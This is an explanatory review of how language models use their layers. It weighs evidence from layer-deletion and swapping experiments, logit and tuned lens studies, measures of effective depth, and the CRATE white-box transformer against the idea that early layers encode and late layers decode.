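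Rhymes show that models can look back many tokens for a sound and then hold it briefly. Researchers could test whether models treat the pieces of a word in the same way by using pairs of words that start with the same two tokens. They would replace the vector before one word with the vector before the other and check whether the third token changes. Then they could repeat the test while blocking attention from the second token to that vector. If the third token still changes, the first token must have passed on information about the word. If not, the model was looking back at that vector.

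## How far the two-phase account holds

The two-phase account holds that a network joins fragments into words in its earlier layers (encoding) and spells words out again in its later ones (decoding). This is a stronger claim than that the network does both, since it could do both at every depth, or switch from one to the other at a different layer for each token.

Experiments on whole layers support a loose version of this claim. Models need their first layers, and in several models the layers after the middle affect little besides the next token. But the location of the boundary depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and there is hardly any evidence that the second half of the network reverses the first.

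### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested how much language models depend on each layer. In one experiment they deleted a layer, so that the residual stream passed it by unchanged. In another they swapped two adjacent layers. They ran both experiments at every depth in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers, and compared the output with the intact model's.

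When layers were deleted or swapped, the models kept 72–95% of their accuracy without retraining, and those with more layers were more robust. The damage was greatest at the first and last layers. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the output and left the probability spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in Pythia, while GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting.

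This tolerance makes sense because the stream is a sum. If two layers add g₁ and g₂ to a vector h, the result is

h + g₁(h) + g₂(h + g₁(h))

Without the first layer, the output is h + g₂(h). The network loses g₁(h), and the second layer may also compute something different because its input has changed. If each layer's output hardly depends on the other's, their order makes little difference.

Deleting a layer shows how well the rest of the network works without it, but not what the layer does. Lad and colleagues suggest that deleting the first layer does damage because that layer works as an extension of the embedding. Without it, every later layer receives vectors unlike any it received in training. This explanation is simpler than detokenization, which also seems to fit the damage. In Pythia models, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token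 and can't join tokens together. Much of the joining in these models happens in the next few layers, and deleting any one of those layers doesn't make the model collapse.

A small effect is just as ambiguous. It may reflect compensation, which also complicates patching, or the layer may matter only in rare cases. For example, a layer that held facts about composers would hardly affect an average over a million tokens of general text.

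A model may work without any one of several layers but fail when all of them are removed together. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, removed blocks of adjacent layers and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, normally has a perplexity of 34.7. Removing layers 12–15 raised it to 126.5, and removing layers 5–8 raised it to about 16,000. But removing late layers can do more damage than removing early ones. In Amber-7B, an open model with 32 layers and a normal perplexity of 11.0, removing layers 1–2 raised it to 26.9, while removing layers 27–28 raised it to 55.7.

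### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined their results with earlier findings into a hypothesis of four stages. The first two correspond to encoding and the last two to decoding:

| Stage | Proposed work | Main signs |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | Severe damage from deletion; attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the output |
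| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that are no longer useful and adjusts the final scores | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The NeurIPS 2025 version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls the last stage residual calibration instead of sharpening. The new name fits the data better, because in some Pythia models the prediction becomes less certain in the final layers.

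One piece of evidence for the first stage is that the share of attention going to the previous five tokens is highest in early layers and falls with depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) object in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that this fall doesn't show that later heads have stopped integrating information, because they could be taking in a wider context.

To study the later stages, Lad and colleagues classified neurons by their output weights. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the output matrix gives its direct effect on the score of every token. A prediction neuron strongly raises a few scores and barely changes the rest, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers a few. Across 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, prediction neurons appeared around the middle, were most common about 85% of the way through, and then became rarer. Suppression neurons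 were most common in the last few layers. This is good evidence that late layers contain more neurons for choosing tokens, but it doesn't show whether those neurons start from a whole word or from a loose set of clues about what comes next.

Ensembling is the idea that a model's output combines contributions from many neurons, which would explain why removing a late layer can do so little harm. To test this, the researchers trained probes to predict from these neurons whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that used several neurons did better than those that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself. But extra inputs usually help a probe, so this is weak evidence for ensembling.

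Lad and colleagues stress that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and several stages can overlap. Their curves are also averages over many tokens. If some tokens changed from features to predictions at layer 10 and others at layer 25, the average could look like a long, gradual stage even if no individual token changed gradually.

### Guesses in the early layers

A different view is that a model guesses the next token almost immediately and spends the remaining layers improving the guess. The blogger nostalgebraist briefly raised this idea in 2020, in the post that introduced the logit lens, but gave no measurements of how much the guesses change. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) measured these changes in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, using the tuned lens on GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They call the process "guess-then-refine".

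One paper recorded the top-ranked token after every layer as models processed passages from Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third of cases at the output. Almost 80% of these early choices had changed by the final layer. When the early choice was a rare token, it changed nearly every time. The paper reports the overall revision rate inconsistently, as more than 80% in one place and roughly 60–80% in another.

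The finding depends on the lens. The plain logit lens shows mostly rare tokens in the same layers, probably because it can't decode them. The tuned lens has the opposite problem, because training rewards it for matching the final output. Suppose that an early vector contained no information about the next token. The lens would then have to produce the same distribution q everywhere, and the q that minimises its average error, measured as the divergence from the final distributions pᵢ, is their mean:

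q = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ

The highest entries in this mean belong to frequent tokens such as "the", so the lens could show "the" even if the network had done nothing to promote it.

Gupta and colleagues tested for a related bias by training a new lens in which "the" had a thousandth of its usual weight. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers, so the guesses are less likely to come entirely from the lens's training, though the test covered only one token. The test also doesn't show whether later layers use the guess. To find out, researchers would have to remove the part of the early vector that favours frequent tokens and check whether the final prediction gets worse.

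Even if the early guesses about the next token are real, they are compatible with encoding. The vector at the end of "the Eiffel Tower" could identify the monument while a lens that reads it as a prediction shows "is". A preference for common tokens needs only a few of the vector's thousands of dimensions. In Llama-2-7b, frequent tokens dominate the lens's output in the same early layers that join fragments into words, but nobody has measured both processes in the same vectors. The embedding alone can also supply a crude guess of the next token.

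The depth at which the final answer appears depends on the kind of token, which is harder to reconcile with fixed phases. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8b, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. So the output for an easy token is readable long before the supposed decoding phase begins.

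Facts whose answers span several tokens show a similar spread. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Single-token answers emerged around layer 15. This fits the idea that choosing the first piece of a name takes the most layers. However, when the models gave wrong answers, the first tokens of longer answers did not need more layers than single-token answers, though later tokens still tended to emerge at earlier layers than the first.

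The paper's best causal evidence comes from tasks with fixed options. Gupta and colleagues took the vector at the answer position from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and inserted it into a run on a multiple-choice question with the answers A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but beyond a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". Later attention can evidently still bring in what the model needs from the rest of the prompt after an early replacement. By the later layers, the vector already determines which kind of answer the model will write. The two-phase account predicts this result, which doesn't depend on a lens.

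### Whether late layers compute anything new

If the second half only decodes, its layers should contribute to the current prediction but produce little that the model needs elsewhere. Csordás and colleagues tested this mainly on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school maths problems for most measurements. They skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the outputs of later layers changed. With u for what a later layer normally adds to the stream and u′ for what it adds after the skip, the measure is

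‖u − u′‖ / ‖u‖

Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed the outputs of later layers. Layers in the second half had little effect on one another, though they mattered as much as earlier layers for the current prediction. When layers were skipped only at earlier positions, those in the second half had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few at the very top. The logit lens predictions also began to match the final prediction about halfway through the model.

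The architecture alone would cause some decline. Layer 70's output can reach later positions only through attention in layers 71–80, whereas layer 10's output can reach them through any of the 70 layers that follow it. Later layers also add to a longer vector. If every layer's output had the same length and was at right angles to the others, layer ℓ's output would be about 1/√ℓ times as long as the stream, or 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.11 at layer 80. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) cites an analysis attributing part of this weakness to normalization, but notes that a smaller contribution can still be useful. Neither effect would produce the sharp drop that Csordás and colleagues found near the middle, so the model must have learned at least some of the division between the two phases.

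They also draw a stronger conclusion, that models don't use extra depth to build more complex results. To measure this, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e:

d = Σ ℓ·e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ

The score did not rise with the number of hops in a question or the difficulty of a maths problem. In another experiment, the researchers fitted linear maps from every layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to every layer of the 14-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the researchers think the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. But this pattern mainly shows that the two models carry out computations in a similar order. The larger model could still compute information that no layer of the smaller one predicts.

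Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the tests to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The change of phase came at a similar relative depth in smaller and larger models. It came no later in versions trained to reason at length, and no later on competition maths than on simple language tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models improve by writing more steps rather than by doing more computation for each token.

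These averages could miss composition within a few layers. The spider-to-ant swaps show that Claude models answer some questions in successive steps within a single pass. The depth score is poorly suited to detecting these steps, because it measures effects on later tokens and the second step may happen at the position that produces the answer. Csordás and colleagues also found that small models trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps of a calculation, so the architecture doesn't force a model to use a fixed depth.

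Training also affects the late layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested models that start shallow and gain layers during training. Skipping late layers harmed their predictions substantially more than it harmed those of ordinary models, and their intermediate predictions agreed less with the final ones. Changing the normalization is a less certain way to make late layers more useful. In the same study, one scheme designed to do this had the opposite effect. In *DepthBench* (2026), the vectors at different depths became broadly similar in five designs.

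Kim and Lim challenge the idea that layers make independent refinements. For two layers, they isolate the part of the second layer's output that exists only because the first layer ran:

δ = g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

For larger groups, they subtract everything that smaller groups can explain. They then compare the size of this joint part with what the last layer in the group actually writes. In seven Pythia, OLMo and Amber models, the ratio for pairs rose from 0.30–0.43 at the start of training, or the earliest available checkpoint, to 0.52–0.80 at the end. For groups of six it rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.37–1.40. (It can exceed 1 because the joint part is not a share of the output.)

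Removing the joint part did more damage than removing a random vector of the same length in all 35 combinations of model and group size. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint part raised perplexity 809-fold, while removing the random vector doubled it. The margins were small in Amber-7B. A random vector is a lenient comparison because most directions in the space have little effect. Removing an equally large part of the same layer's ordinary output would be a fairer test.

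The joint part's location matters more to the two-phase account than its size does. In Pythia-410M, it is concentrated just after the start, which agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that early layers build on each other. In Amber-7B, the most strongly connected groups of two, three and four layers are all between layers 27 and 30. At least one model therefore has late layers that depend heavily on their neighbours, so the account's description of the second half can't hold for every model.

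Protein models offer another comparison because their tokens stand for amino acids rather than pieces of words. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that they too have many late layers that can be removed with little effect on later computation, at least in models with 150 million parameters or more. Models that don't generate their output from left to right had a second such region in their early layers. The study's tentative explanation is that these layers refine features at each position without much affecting other positions. The early layers in those models don't seem to fit the pattern of fragile first layers that Lad and colleagues describe.

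### Whether the two halves mirror each other

Lad and colleagues speculate that the second half of a language model is "dual" to the first. Models are fragile at both ends, and early layers assemble tokens into words while late layers split words back into tokens. The first half also builds complex representations, which suppression neurons in the second half could remove. Lad and colleagues leave this idea to future work.

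In the strictest version, each late layer undoes one particular early layer. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, derive a transformer-like network with approximately this property, which they call CRATE. They start with a definition of a good representation. The token vectors, which form the columns of a matrix Z, should lie close to a few low-dimensional subspaces, be spread out overall and have few non-zero entries. Training and architecture should therefore increase

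R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₁

The first term, R(Z) = ½ log det(I + αZᵀZ), estimates how many bits it takes to store all the vectors to a given precision. The second estimates the cost of storing their projections onto K subspaces U₁, …, U_K:

Rᶜ(Z) = ½ Σₖ log det(I + β(UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))

The third penalises non-zero entries. The constants α and β depend on the precision, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

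Each layer improves this objective in two small steps. The first lowers Rᶜ by moving the vectors against its gradient. The exact gradient requires a matrix inverse for every subspace, so Yu and colleagues approximate it and arrive at

(UₖᵀZ) softmax((UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))

This is an attention head whose queries, keys and values all come from the same projection. It moves each token towards similar tokens in its subspace. The second step replaces the MLP. It uses a learned dictionary D and one step of a standard algorithm for sparse coding:

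ReLU(Z − ηDᵀ(DZ − Z) − ηλ)

Here η is the step size, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero.

To get a decoder, Yu and colleagues use the fact that moving vectors towards a subspace is equivalent to removing noise from them. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise little by little, rely on the mathematics of running such a process in both directions. A simplified calculation shows why small steps are easy to reverse. If an encoding layer computes f(z) = z + εu(z), let the decoding layer compute g(z) = z − εu(z). Then

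g(f(z)) = z + ε[u(z) − u(z + εu(z))]

For a smooth u, the bracket is roughly proportional to ε, so the remaining error is of order ε². For example, an encoding layer might shrink the part of a vector outside its subspace by 10%, and the matching decoding layer would enlarge it by 10%, leaving 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of the original. The decoder has to undo the last encoding layer first, so it consists of nearly the same layers in reverse order. The inverse holds for the data distribution as a whole and doesn't guarantee that every individual input can be recovered.

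The design works in practice, at least at modest scale. Yu and colleagues report results competitive with standard transformers on images and text. *Masked Completion via Structured Diffusion with White-Box Transformers* (2024) uses matching encoder and decoder layers to restore hidden parts of images. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), successive CRATE layers make the vectors more compressed and sparse. But these networks are designed to have the mirrored structure. Ordinary transformers have separate matrices for queries, keys and values, and their training doesn't directly reward a low Rᶜ.

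A language model also differs from an image autoencoder in that it should predict the next token, not reproduce its input. If its second half exactly inverted the first, it would only repeat the current token. At most, the late layers could use the early layers' correspondence between tokens and words in reverse, to turn a different word into tokens.

To reverse the joining of fragments, a model would have to spread one vector over several positions. An image autoencoder can do this because it restores all the patches in one pass. A language model has to predict only one token at each position and produces the rest of the word in later passes. In most of the models Lad and colleagues studied, attention weakens relative to the MLPs towards the final layers, so the early heads that join fragments have no obvious late counterpart. GPT-2 is an exception because its attention rises in the final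 layers. Lad and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output.

The measured depths don't show two matching halves either:

| Event | Models | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of a word joined | Llama-2-7b | mostly in the first fifth |
| Layers switch from opposing the stream to reinforcing it | Qwen2.5 and versions trained further | 43–75% |
| Logit lens begins to agree with the output | Qwen2.5 and versions trained further | 75–97%, with one outlier at 7% |
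| Word in the output language overtakes the English one | Largest Llama-2 | last eighth |
| Jacobian lens shows mainly the next token | Claude | from about 92% |

The two Qwen2.5 rows come from Hu and colleagues, who used the same models and texts for both. The gap between the rows is large enough to suggest that there is no single boundary, though Hu and colleagues warn that their measures are somewhat unstable. Joining fragments and finally converting to tokens take up roughly similar shares of the depth, but these figures come from different models, and most of the network lies between the two stages. The peak in intrinsic dimension and the double peaks in Llama-3.3-70b also don't fit a symmetrical rise and fall.

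Researchers also disagree about which half of the model builds representations and which half clears them. Csordás and colleagues measured the angle between each layer's output and the residual stream. In much of the first half, the outputs pointed against the stream, which the researchers interpret as erasing information. In the second half, the outputs reinforced the stream. Lad and colleagues found suppression neurons in the late layers, which suggests the reverse. Both observations can be correct, since a layer can lower the scores of some tokens while lengthening the stream vector. But in that case, neither observation is good evidence that late layers undo early ones.

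A direct test would feed an early layer's output to the supposedly matching late layer and check whether the result is close to the early layer's input. None of these studies ran this test on an ordinary language model.

### Claims and evidence

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and late layers do different work | Deletion does most damage at the ends; late layers mainly affect the current token | Boundaries range from 43% to 97% of the depth in the same model family; easy tokens appear by layer 5 of 32 | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Llama-3-8b |
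| There are four stages | Local attention comes early, prediction neurons peak at about 85%, suppression neurons come last | The curves average over tokens; some protein models have early layers with little effect | GPT-2, Pythia and Phi; protein models |
| Models guess first and then refine | Frequent tokens lead early, and most of these choices change | The result depends on a trained lens; no test shows that later layers use the guesses | GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b |
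| Late layers only refine the current prediction | Skipping them barely affects later tokens | Late layers are strongly connected in Amber-7B and matter more in models that gain layers during training | Llama 3.1, Qwen, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, depth-grown models |
| Harder problems don't use more depth | Csordás and colleagues and Hu and colleagues found no increase | Claude models use successive steps on some questions; small models trained on maths use more depth for later steps | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Claude, small maths models |
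| The second half mirrors the first | Some models are fragile at both ends; Yu and colleagues derive a network with matching layers | A language model doesn't return its input; phase lengths differ; no direct test on ordinary models | GPT-2 and Pythia (speculation only), CRATE (by design) |
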